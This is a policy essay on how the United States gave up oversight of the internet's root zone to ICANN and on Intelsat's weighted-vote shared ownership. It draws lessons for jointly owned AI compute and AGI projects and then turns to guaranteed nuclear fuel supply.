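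In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who took part in many of these events and has written a history of them. Mueller blames much of the delay on ICANN. When ICANN started in 1998, the Commerce Department insisted that it create a membership with some say in electing its board. ICANN's lawyers resisted, and the organisation put off the elections for three years and reduced the number of elected seats. Voters then chose several of its critics. The rest of the board kept them out of its decisions, and ICANN eventually used its power to abolish the elections.

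After that, few people trusted ICANN to run the naming system unsupervised, and the US government decided it could not give up its oversight. Other governments resented that oversight, but it was also the main outside check on ICANN, which had got rid of its own checks. Anyone who wanted to end US oversight had to find another way to hold ICANN to account.

### The pressure from other governments

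As early as 2000, the European Commission told the American authorities that they should give up their remaining powers over ICANN, according to *E PLURIBUS ENUM* (2001). The Commission thought governments should share whatever oversight was necessary rather than leave ICANN on its own, beginning with a committee that already advised ICANN.

The dispute then moved to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments at Geneva could not agree on how to govern the internet. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a detailed account on a website for internet specialists, reports that some governments left Tunis planning an intergovernmental council for the internet. They instead got the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to anyone but cannot make binding decisions. They also got the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which governments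 have disagreed about ever since.

The other main forum was the ITU. According to CircleID, its members negotiated intensely in 2010 over whether their resolutions should mention organisations such as ICANN, and one proposal would have deleted every reference. At the end of 2012, at a conference on the international telecommunication regulations that divided the membership, other governments repeatedly pointed out that the United States kept special power over the internet's core functions while telling them that no government should control those functions. Mueller thinks this persuaded the Obama administration to give up that power, as the United States had promised in 1998.

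The following year Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance. The agency's programmes had nothing to do with the IANA contract, and control over top-level domains would not have helped it read email. But governments that had just learned how much the United States could see were less willing to accept its formal authority over anything else online. Brazil favoured state sovereignty, but it offered a way to settle the dispute by arguing that if the Americans wanted a system with no government in charge, they should give up their own authority over it.

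### The announcement and its conditions

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community". In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups all help make the rules. At NETmundial, a conference that Brazil sponsored soon afterwards, speakers lined up behind separate microphones for governments, business and civil society. The chair called on each line in turn, so a minister could have to wait for a student to speak.

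NTIA asked ICANN to convene the people who would write the plan, and said in advance what the plan had to achieve. It needed broad support in the community, and had to:

- support and strengthen the multistakeholder model;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of the customers and partners who use the IANA services;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace its oversight with that of a government-led or intergovernmental body. Both chambers of Congress had passed resolutions supporting the multistakeholder model, and a plan to give the root zone to the ITU would have had no chance there. One of the reactions ICANN (2014) collected from members of Congress was that the contract should "under no circumstances" go to a government. Ruling out such plans made the handover possible in Washington, but it also meant that the United States alone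 decided that no group of states would inherit its control. Even so, CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reported that the head of the ITU, Hamadoun Touré, welcomed the announcement.

Mueller warned in the same article that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy, and that others would have to keep it in check. The government agreed to make reform of ICANN's accountability a condition of the transition. ICANN therefore had to accept limits on its management to become independent, which gave the people drafting the plan bargaining power they had lacked since the elections ended. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which introduces Mueller's history, describes a struggle between the internet community and ICANN's managers and lawyers that ended in new rules for the whole organisation.

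### The fight in Congress

The contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, but the work took longer, so the government extended it into 2016. By then a group of Republicans led by Senator Ted Cruz was trying to stop the handover. They argued that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China, which would censor it. Stephen Miller, now one of President Trump's closest advisers, warned that "Congress needs to act, or Internet freedom will be lost for good".

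Miller had identified the main difficulty for opponents of the transition. The government's authority came from a contract with an end date, so the administration could complete the transition by letting the contract expire, while opponents needed a majority in Congress to block it. They failed to get one. Democrats and some Republicans supported the transition, and the contract lapsed in 2016. If the government's role had rested on a statute with no end date, Obama would have needed Congress to repeal it, and he would probably not have succeeded.

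The censorship argument was weak because China and Russia did not need the root zone to censor their own networks, and under the new arrangement no government would have a contract that let it give ICANN orders. A better objection was that nobody could be sure how ICANN would behave once the US government could no longer dismiss it. ICANN's early record with elections gave some reason to worry.

### What replaced the contract

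ICANN moved the IANA functions into an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers to separate the people who keep the lists from the people who make policy about them, since anyone who did both could justify almost any entry. The separation is not very deep, because the affiliate's president, Kim Davies, is also the ICANN vice president responsible for IANA services (ICANN, 2026).

The reforms also gave customers of the IANA functions their own committee and the wider community the power to remove ICANN's directors. Someone who thinks ICANN has broken its rules can ask for an independent review. Together, these measures are meant to do what the Commerce Department's notice of termination once did, but no single government can use them.

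Independent review has the most visible weakness. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, published in September 2026, looks at companies that applied to run new top-level domains and took their disputes to ICANN's accountability procedures. A ruling that ICANN acted wrongly has some value to everyone who deals with it later, but some of these companies paid for a case, won it, and still did not get the domain.

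### What stayed American

ICANN is still a California corporation, so it has to obey American courts and law, including sanctions law, and foreign governments that deal with it have to take this into account. Verisign still works on the root zone. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, it has been working with ICANN since 2024 to replace the cryptographic key that lets resolvers check that DNS answers are genuine. American agencies also run three of the thirteen root servers, one each at NASA, the Defense Department and the Army Research Laboratory.

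In 2026, ICANN's board was considering rules under which a new council could revoke the status of any operator of these servers, including the Pentagon. Michael Palage, a lawyer who has worked with ICANN for over 25 years, warned in CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* that this could provoke an executive order "seeking to reclaim the IANA function". He was speculating, and the legal basis for such an order is unclear. But Anthropic, another California company, shut down two models on the day of the government's letter in June 2026, and ICANN would also find it hard to defy an order while disputing it.

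The United States gave up much less by ending this oversight than it did with the Panama Canal, because the organization that maintains the root zone stayed on American territory.

ICANN's main protection is that the root zone would become less useful if a government seized it. The root servers matter because resolvers everywhere use them, and the operators of those resolvers can stop. Karl Auerbach, a critic of ICANN whom voters once elected to its board, argued in a comment on Palage's article that competing sets of root servers work perfectly well as long as they agree on the domains they share. If Washington took back the root zone file and deleted a country from it, engineers elsewhere could publish a copy that still included the country. The internet might split, which would hurt everyone, but the president would no longer control the list that the rest of the world used.

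### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" against Russia in the naming system. He asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains (.ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet .su), arrange for the security certificates of sites in those domains to be withdrawn, and shut down root servers in Russia.

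ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. Marby (2022) expressed concern for Ukraine's people but wrote that ICANN was an independent technical organisation with "no sanction-levying authority" (quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*). He added that the policies agreed by ICANN's community did not let it disconnect a country on its own initiative, and that doing so at one country's request would permanently damage trust in the system. ICANN also lacked the technical means to carry out parts of the request. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off* explains that ICANN cannot revoke certificates or switch off other operators' root servers.

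Some Ukrainians took this badly. In an ICANN mailing list exchange, *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access* (Teelucksingh, 2022), Oksana Prykhodko wrote from Kyiv during the bombing that Elon Musk had sent satellite terminals to the city's shelters while ICANN had given Ukraine's networks no "real support". CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) argued the other side. It said that removing Russia would have cut ordinary Russians off from independent news, which suited President Putin, and that if ICANN bypassed its own procedures in one war, it would face the same demand in the next. This argument seems right, though it is harder for people in Kyiv to accept.

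The refusal is good evidence that ICANN can withstand pressure when public sympathy is almost entirely on one side. SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks ten years earlier, and many companies were leaving Russia that week. The refusal is weaker evidence of independence from the United States, because Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN. An American order to remove a domain would be a real test, but there is no sign that Washington gave one. The old arrangement might also have led to the same result, since an NTIA official in 2022 might have refused to approve the deletion for the same reasons Marby gave. But Moscow, and everyone else, would then have held the US government responsible for the decision.

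### Whether trust followed

Demands for governments to take over weakened only somewhat after 2016 and did not stop, which suggests that American control was not the main grievance.

In late 2014, when the handover had been announced but not completed, industrialised and developing countries at the ITU's conference agreed on wording that governments too are "stakeholders" with a very important role, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (2014). The argument was still going on at the 2022 conference, where US negotiators had to resist more ambitious changes to one of the internet resolutions, according to USCIB, an American business lobby. The DNS Research Federation reported a similar dispute at the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, where defenders of the existing system did well but had to oppose several proposals. The ITU (2026) still reports every year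 on a resolution about its own role in managing domain names and addresses.

The UN held its twenty-year review of the World Summit in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) commits all members to internet governance that is "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent and keeps the old reference to enhanced cooperation. Russia and some developing countries had wanted a separate track in the Forum where governments would negotiate recommendations. They had to accept "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", which each side can interpret in its own way.

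Supporters of the multistakeholder model took comfort from the wording. By *WSIS+20*'s count, the terms "stakeholder" and "multistakeholder" rose from about 1.8 mentions per ten paragraphs in the text agreed at Tunis (22 in 122 paragraphs) to 2.7 in 2015 (19 in 71) and 4 in 2025 (51 in 127). But governments excluded everyone else from the room where they negotiated the 2025 text, so the count is a better measure of the language they would accept than of how they would act.

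Individual governments' positions are more informative than the compromise text. In 2000 the European Commission wanted governments to supervise ICANN together. In 2025 the European Union defended the multistakeholder approach, while members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, complained of a "governance deficit" in which the Global North makes the decisions, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). This is roughly what we would expect if the critics had always objected to different things. European governments disliked a privilege that only the United States had, and the handover ended it. Russia's government wanted states to be in charge, which NTIA had ruled out on the first day. A country like Kenya complained that its officials could not afford to attend the meetings that mattered, and replacing one American office with dozens of working groups may have made this worse.

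Several other things changed at the same time, and each could explain some of the result. ICANN reformed itself as part of the handover, so Europeans may trust it because of its new rules rather than American restraint. The anger over Snowden's disclosures would probably have faded anyway. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Russian proposals harder for other governments to support, and Russia has no seat on the ITU's governing council for 2027 to 2030 (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). Governments that once argued about domain names have also moved on to AI, social media and cybercrime. Before the ITU's conference in November 2026, the Internet Society warned against expanding the agency's mandate in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). IT-Online's summary of the priorities that 179 states then agreed, *Governments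 strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), includes AI standards, submarine cables and radio frequencies for use on the Moon, but not domain names.

The same conference re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, to lead the ITU with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Most governments evidently accept an American leader when they have the power to vote her out.

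Mueller goes further, claiming that the handover insulated the internet's registries from geopolitical struggles. He campaigned for it, so he is not a neutral judge, but two events support him. Ukraine's request was refused, and the system came through a year of US objections at the UN. In April 2025 the United States voted against the resolution that prepared the UN review, and in December it told negotiators that it could not support the text. American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep backing the multistakeholder approach. On the final afternoon, the US delegate listed many reservations but let the document pass. If NTIA had still held the contract, other governments would have had much more reason to worry about the US position.

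### Why compute is a harder case

Running the root zone is cheap. Palage puts ICANN's whole annual budget at about $170 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the five hyperscalers spent that much on capital equipment roughly every 100 minutes. Registration fees can support a non-profit that keeps a list but could not fund the world's data centres.

Like the GPS signal, the root zone, the internet's master list of top-level domains, can serve one country without leaving less for others. Every country also needs the list to be the same everywhere, so even governments that distrust each other had a common interest in having a neutral body maintain it. Chip buyers have no such common interest, because if a Chinese developer goes without chips, an American one may get its own sooner and face a weaker competitor.

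The government had also hardly used the power it gave up, so the sacrifice was small and, by the theory of costly signals, was weak evidence of its intentions elsewhere. By contrast, it constantly uses its power over chips. In 2014 a single operator, ICANN, had already run the naming system for over fifteen years, so NTIA could point to its maturity and step back. AI compute has no such operator, only competing companies that would not want a rival's engineers to decide who gets capacity.

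The two cases differ most clearly in whether users can leave. Anyone can copy the root zone file, so an abusive keeper could lose its users. Mueller told Hendrix that AI will also escape territorial control, because open-source models such as China's DeepSeek spread regardless of government objections. That is true of models, but users cannot copy chips such as the H100. Community governance of networks may also be weakening. CircleID's *How the AI Computing Paradigm Is Deconstructing Internet Governance*, from June 2026, argues that AI companies' private networks increasingly bypass the naming system, replacing infrastructure governed by a wider community with infrastructure that only those companies govern.

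### Devices worth copying

The expiry date is the most useful thing to borrow. Washington's controls on chips mostly stay in force until an official removes them, and no official wants the blame if something then goes wrong. If the licence requirement for Brazil lapsed after two years unless the Commerce Department renewed it with published reasons, officials who wanted to keep it would have to make a case, and Brazilian companies could plan around a date. The government would still have the power to keep the requirement if it was determined to, by renewing it as NTIA renewed its contract in 2015.

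NTIA's method of setting conditions and letting others write the plan could work for a narrow function, such as keeping the register of hospitals and public services whose access is guaranteed. Washington might require that the register be secure and that no embargoed country control it, and leave the rest to the people who would use it. As with the IANA affiliate, the office that keeps the register should not also decide who belongs on it. It would check applications against published criteria and have no authority to remove anyone for other reasons. Marby could refuse Ukraine's request quickly because no policy allowed it, and a registrar without discretion could refuse a senator or a minister on the same grounds.

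A customer committee would be easy to set up and would cost Washington little. Data centre operators in Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil could report how long each licence took and how often a provider interrupted service. If officials had promised decisions within 60 days and the committee recorded a median of 140, the delay would be public, and a dependent state could judge its risk from the record rather than from official statements. In Mueller's experience, specialists and large companies end up doing most of the participating because it takes time and money. Someone would therefore have to pay for the Kenyan hospital to attend, or the committee would soon consist of the hyperscalers' biggest clients.

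Independent review is worth copying only if the reviewer can order a remedy. A domain applicant who wins a ruling but doesn't get the domain loses some money, while a hospital cut off from its AI services could go eight months without them before winning its case. The reviewer should at least be able to order a provider to restore access while the case continues, unless the government can show that an emergency justifies an exception.

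ICANN's community can dismiss its board because ICANN has no shareholders and depends on that community's acceptance. The same arrangement would not work at the companies that now own the chips. Microsoft's shareholders choose its board, and they would not share that right with foreign customers. Users could have such a power only over an organisation that held computing capacity on their behalf.

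## Shared ownership and weighted votes: Intelsat and proposals for AI

Foreign users could vote on how computing power is run if they owned part of it. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) worked this way. From 1964 its members jointly paid for satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, and each voted roughly in proportion to what it paid. Satellite capacity is closer to compute than the GPS signal or the root zone are, because a circuit carrying a call from Paris to New York isn't available to anyone else.

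### Why the United States wanted partners

In the summer of 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own satellite system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar say they think AT&T would probably have served only rich countries, because most traffic ran between the United States and Europe and AT&T's medium-altitude satellites needed costly ground stations to track them across the sky. The US government wanted to reach poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, so it could win quickly there.

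Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) was founded on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978), the company's own history. Comsat was a private company with the public task of setting up a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

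The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. But it needed other countries to agree to ground stations on their soil, and the radio frequencies reserved for space were decided at an international conference where each country had one vote. A system imposed by Washington would also have made poor propaganda. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get. Forethought finds that foreign governments had put no substantial pressure on Washington to share.

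### The interim agreement of 1964

The first members signed an interim agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. It gave each member a quota (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). A member with a 6% quota paid 6% of the cost of the satellites and their control equipment, owned 6% of them, and had 6 votes on the governing committee. Members expected to spend $200 million in all.

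Negotiators set the quotas from estimates of international telephone traffic, so the heaviest user paid the most and had the most votes. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. Comsat held the American quota, which Forethought puts at 60.1% at the start. Forethought also says the quota could never fall below 50.5%, because the agreement limited later members to a combined 17%. The starting figure is probably a little low, since a 17% reduction would have cut it to 49.9%. A starting quota of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%, which is closer to the stated minimum.

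The committee tried to act unanimously and mostly did. When it failed, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so Comsat could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the rates that users paid, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. The rule did not name the United States, but if Comsat had 61 votes, a proposal needed 73.5, so it could pass only with the support of both Comsat and other members.

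Canada, Australia and Japan, which Washington had brought into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, had 8.5 votes between them. Even with their support, Comsat needed about 4 more votes, mainly from Europe. But if the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days over the first global system's satellites, budget, contracts or launches, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own. The three countries' support was then enough, so Europe could delay the first satellites by two months but not block them.

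Comsat also managed the system day to day, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, as long as they used them for the shared system. European governments wanted contracts for their own companies. The agreement required Comsat to spread work in proportion to quotas, but only among bids that matched in quality, price and delivery. American companies were ahead on all three, so the rule did little for European companies at first.

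The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. But the interim terms would stay in force until members agreed on new ones, so any delay favoured the Americans. The members hoped to finish by the start of 1970 but took three years longer.

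### The permanent agreement of 1973

The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. Under its terms, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), Intelsat owned the satellites, and each member's share of the capital matched its share of actual traffic. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service.

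On the new board of governors, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. If American traffic had been half of the total, Comsat would have paid half of the capital but cast only 40% of the votes. The other governors would have divided the excess ten percentage points equally, which would have helped the smallest most. A simple majority was no longer enough for substantive decisions, which needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had.

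With 40% of the votes, the United States needed another 26.7 percentage points and at least three other governors to pass a proposal. It could block a two-thirds vote on its own, but on a board of about twenty, the size the treaty aimed for, seventeen governors could adopt a proposal over American objections. To prevent that, the United States needed three allies. Governments also met in an assembly with one vote each, though on general policy the assembly could only make recommendations. Comsat's role as manager ended in 1979.

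The United States gave up its veto, its majority and the management of the system. In return, it got a working system quickly and chose the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its satellites were geostationary (each stayed above one point on the equator), so poorer countries could use simpler ground stations. Intelsat then had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

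This was a good bargain for both sides, and the United States kept its promise to renegotiate. But all parties had expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States gave up power that would have lost value anyway. Forethought notes that the United States would have less reason to make the same trade in AI if its lead were growing. The American share of new AI chips has been rising, so this probably applies today.

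### Where Intelsat's limits showed

#### Rockets stayed outside the pool

Intelsat's members shared the satellites but not the rockets that launched them. The interim agreement excluded launchers from both the shared costs and the shared inventions. The United States was the only member that could launch such satellites. Forethought's timeline lists presidential orders from 1965 and 1967 against launching communications satellites for anyone but Intelsat.

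The United States applied this policy to Symphonie, a joint French-German communications satellite. France and Germany asked the United States to launch it because Europe's own rocket, Europa, had failed. Washington agreed on condition that they use Symphonie for experiments and not sell commercial services in competition with Intelsat, and an American rocket launched it in December 1974. European governments had decided in July 1973 to build the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

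Ariane's supporters could point to the American terms as proof that Europe needed its own launcher. The terms were only part of the reason, since France had wanted an independent rocket for years and the failure of Europa had left Europe with nothing comparable. But voting rights in Intelsat did not help France and Germany when they needed a launch, which Intelsat did not cover. Similarly, owning part of a shared data centre would not help a country get new chips unless the agreement covered those too.

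#### Intersputnik

The Soviet Union proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allied countries in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* calls it "an open international organization", and each member had one vote. This was fairer to small countries than Intelsat's system, but Intersputnik stayed tiny. The Soviet Union had less to offer because it was behind in the technology and used most of its long-distance capacity at home. Governments evidently preferred Intelsat's larger network even with a smaller vote, although Cold War loyalties also kept many of them out of Intersputnik.

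#### Competition and privatisation

The permanent agreement still referred to a single global system, but it let members set up separate ones after consulting Intelsat, and the assembly could only advise against them. Domestic satellites appeared in the 1970s and regional systems such as Eutelsat in the 1980s. President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat from 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

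Intelsat's members kept shared ownership going for 37 years, but only while the richest among them needed it. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate, so competition on the busy routes between rich countries also lowered prices for poor countries that no competitor wanted to serve. Rich members gradually lost interest in paying for those lower prices, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

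### Proposals to share ownership of AI

Most proposals for jointly owned AI projects aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can match the best people at practically all economically valuable mental work. Giving a hospital in Nairobi dependable access to ordinary computing power is at most a secondary aim, although a joint project would need a great many chips and might end up controlling most of them.

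In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar offered "Intelsat for AGI" as a model to consider rather than a finished plan. They recommended starting with a few allies, signing an interim agreement first, and weighting votes so that the United States would join. They also noted that military uses matter more for AI than for satellites, and that private companies, not governments, have developed it. But allies could bargain harder over AI, because the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology for its satellites.

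MacAskill set out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in "good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes.

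Members would agree not to train models using more than a set amount of computation (initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations) unless the project approved. The project would pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI for it. MacAskill wants this near-monopoly so that the developer could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and he wants several governments in charge so that none could use AGI to rule the others. He concedes that a monopoly might be bureaucratic and could itself concentrate power. In a note to the plan, Forethought says he has become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems do what people intend.

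Bostrom (2025), a philosopher, proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies keep control of AI and that investors worldwide be able to buy their shares. He argues that property law is older and sturdier than any new treaty, and that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly own. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to confiscate them. He admits that people in poor countries would have little influence, but compares this with the alternatives. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he estimates world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and an AI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96.

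Bostrom's plan would help foreign shareholders more than foreign users. A share in Nvidia pays dividends but gives no right to buy a chip, and he accepts that the company's home government might restrict sales abroad. Malaysians could already buy Nvidia shares in November 2026, but Malaysian data centres still faced the new licence requirement.

A fourth idea is to model an AI laboratory on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to national income but have one vote each. The AI laboratory would buy its own chips and hire staff from every member. Small countries would have more say than in any of the other plans, so the United States would be least likely to put its best technology into this one.

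| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Where they stand | Who could seize them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (2025) | Left open; on Intelsat's later model, the organisation | Left open | The state where each site stands |
| MacAskill's design (2026) | The project, or each founding state in one variant | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Each host state, unless the other founders disabled the chips first |
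| Open global investment | The AI companies, or the cloud companies they rent from | Mostly in the companies' home country, with some abroad if possible | The home state, and other host states for sites on their soil |
| CERN-style laboratory | The laboratory | In one or a few host states | The host state, by breaking the treaty |

### Counting the votes

Under MacAskill's plan, most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could carry them alone with its 52%. Major decisions need two-thirds:

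66.7 − 52 = 14.7 more points

The other eight founders have 15 points, just enough to pass a major decision with the United States if all eight agree. If they held equal shares of about 1.9 points each and one refused, the United States and the other seven would have 65.1 points and need another 1.5 from elsewhere. The United States can block any major decision because everyone else together has only 48 points. The others can also block one by withholding more than 33.3 of those points.

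| Rule | US share of votes | What the US needs for a major decision | Can others act over a US objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | About 61% | 12.5 more points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | No |
| Intelsat, 1973 | At most 40% | 26.7 more points and three other governors | Yes, if all but three governors agree |
| MacAskill's design, 2026 | 52% | 14.7 more points | No |

But this count assumes that all 100 points carry votes. Companies' equity does not, and the project would sell its 23 points gradually. At the start, or if companies bought all 23, only 77 points would be able to vote:

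52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. In MacAskill's main text, a major decision also needs the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this safeguard. Any government negotiating such a treaty should insist on restoring it, or on counting votes against all 100 points, including any unsold ones.

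A blocking vote also helps only if action requires a decision that the vote can block. The plan's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and declaring that a country is no longer in good standing. Prices and the division of computing capacity among members are not on the list, so the United States could settle both by simple majority. In a shortage, a dependent state would probably care most about those two matters. Intelsat's founders did better in 1964 by including user charges among the fourteen matters that needed extra votes.

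Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, would suit AI compute only with a cap. American companies and their customers use so much compute that the United States would have a large majority, while countries with few chips would have little chance to earn votes. The 1973 rule would address part of this problem by capping a member's votes at 40% and dividing the excess equally among the others. If the United States had 70% of the use and nine other members had the rest, the cap would release 30 percentage points, or 3.3 for each of the nine, so a member with 1% of the use would have 4.3% of the votes.

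### Leaks, seizure and reluctant companies

#### Leaks

Every additional member gives spies more people and sites to target. Bostrom thinks this risk could be severe for a CERN-style laboratory, whose staff would come from all over the world and might in some cases have diplomatic protection. CERN's physicists publish their findings, but a stolen AI model could be copied and misused within hours. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from American military satellite programmes, because US arms-export rules applied to it as an international organisation.

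MacAskill proposes starting with countries that already trust one another with secrets, and encrypting the finished model so that any six of the nine founders, but no fewer, could unlock it. This would protect a stored copy well, but a running model is normally unencrypted, so the data centre's operator would still have to be trustworthy. Limiting full access to nine countries also makes the project less legitimate to the other 180 or so, a loss that MacAskill openly regrets.

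#### Seizure by the host state

Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, outside any country's territory, and each member could own the ground stations in its own country, whereas data centres have to be built inside some country's borders. If the United States hosted half of a joint project's chips and decided to keep them, its partners could sue or protest, but American police could keep them out of the data centres.

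Bostrom prefers private property to a treaty partly because of how an earlier agreement on atomic energy failed. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation after the war. In 1946, once the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the cooperation, and Britain spent heavily to develop its own bomb. With private property, the US constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes it, and foreign owners can sue for that compensation. This would give an investor some protection, but it would not help a ministry that needed the machines to keep running. A government can also stop a company from serving foreigners without taking its property.

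MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding state access to switches that could disable the project's chips. This would make seizing a data centre much less attractive, because the chips might be disabled first. He doubts that the United States would agree, and his preferred fallback is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The United States would accept this more readily, but it offers weaker protection. A partner could keep its own chips from a thief by destroying them, but could not destroy those owned by the United States.

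#### Companies that do not want to sell

When Congress created Comsat, AT&T had plans and an experimental programme but no global network to give up. Congress also made Comsat easier for AT&T and other carriers to accept by letting them buy half of the company. The owners of AI compute already have the equipment and are making money from it. An American or international body would have to buy it from them, force them to sell, or outspend them on new chips.

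Intelsat was expected to cost $200 million, or about $2 billion in today's money. Comsat raised the same sum from investors in 1964. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project's runs to be several times larger than they would otherwise be. If the countries holding the reserved 10% paid nothing, the American share of the cost of even a $1 trillion run would be about $580 billion.

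He hopes to win companies over with contracts, very large training runs and the chance to buy equity. Some developers might agree, particularly those that own few chips and struggle to pay for more. Google seems to have much less reason to agree, since it has its own chips, data centres and models, and the treaty would forbid it to train its next model without permission. Only a government seriously frightened of AI would probably override companies of this size, and a frightened American government might prefer to take control by itself.

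A smaller pool that left the companies alone would avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose a group of dependent states bought 100,000 H100s for hospitals, universities and public services, and borrowed Intelsat's rules on use, investment and equal rates. At the H100's release price, the chips would cost $3.4 billion. A country such as Kenya could take half a percent, or 500 chips, for $17 million plus its share of the building and electricity costs. The members could not train frontier models with this pool, but they could run existing ones, and no single member could cut off another if they spread the chips among several countries. After some years they would need new chips, and would still depend on an American supplier and American export rules to get them.

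## Guaranteed supply: nuclear fuel and quotas for AI chips

Owners of nuclear power stations know the problem of depending on one country for replacement fuel. Reactors need new fuel every year or two, and for a long time the United States sold nearly all the enriched uranium used by reactors outside the Soviet bloc.

### How the United States came to fuel other countries' reactors

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need 2% to 4%, and bombs need more than 90%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the owner of a plant that makes reactor fuel can adapt it to make bomb material. Governments have therefore argued since 1946 about who should be allowed to enrich uranium.

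The United States first proposed that no country should control dangerous atomic work. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new atomic energy commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect other atomic work. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The commission endorsed the Baruch Plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect. In Kydd's terms, the first round put far too much at stake for two states that trusted each other so little.

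President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector and adviser. The United States supplied most of the uranium itself, under separate agreements in which each recipient government promised to use it peacefully.

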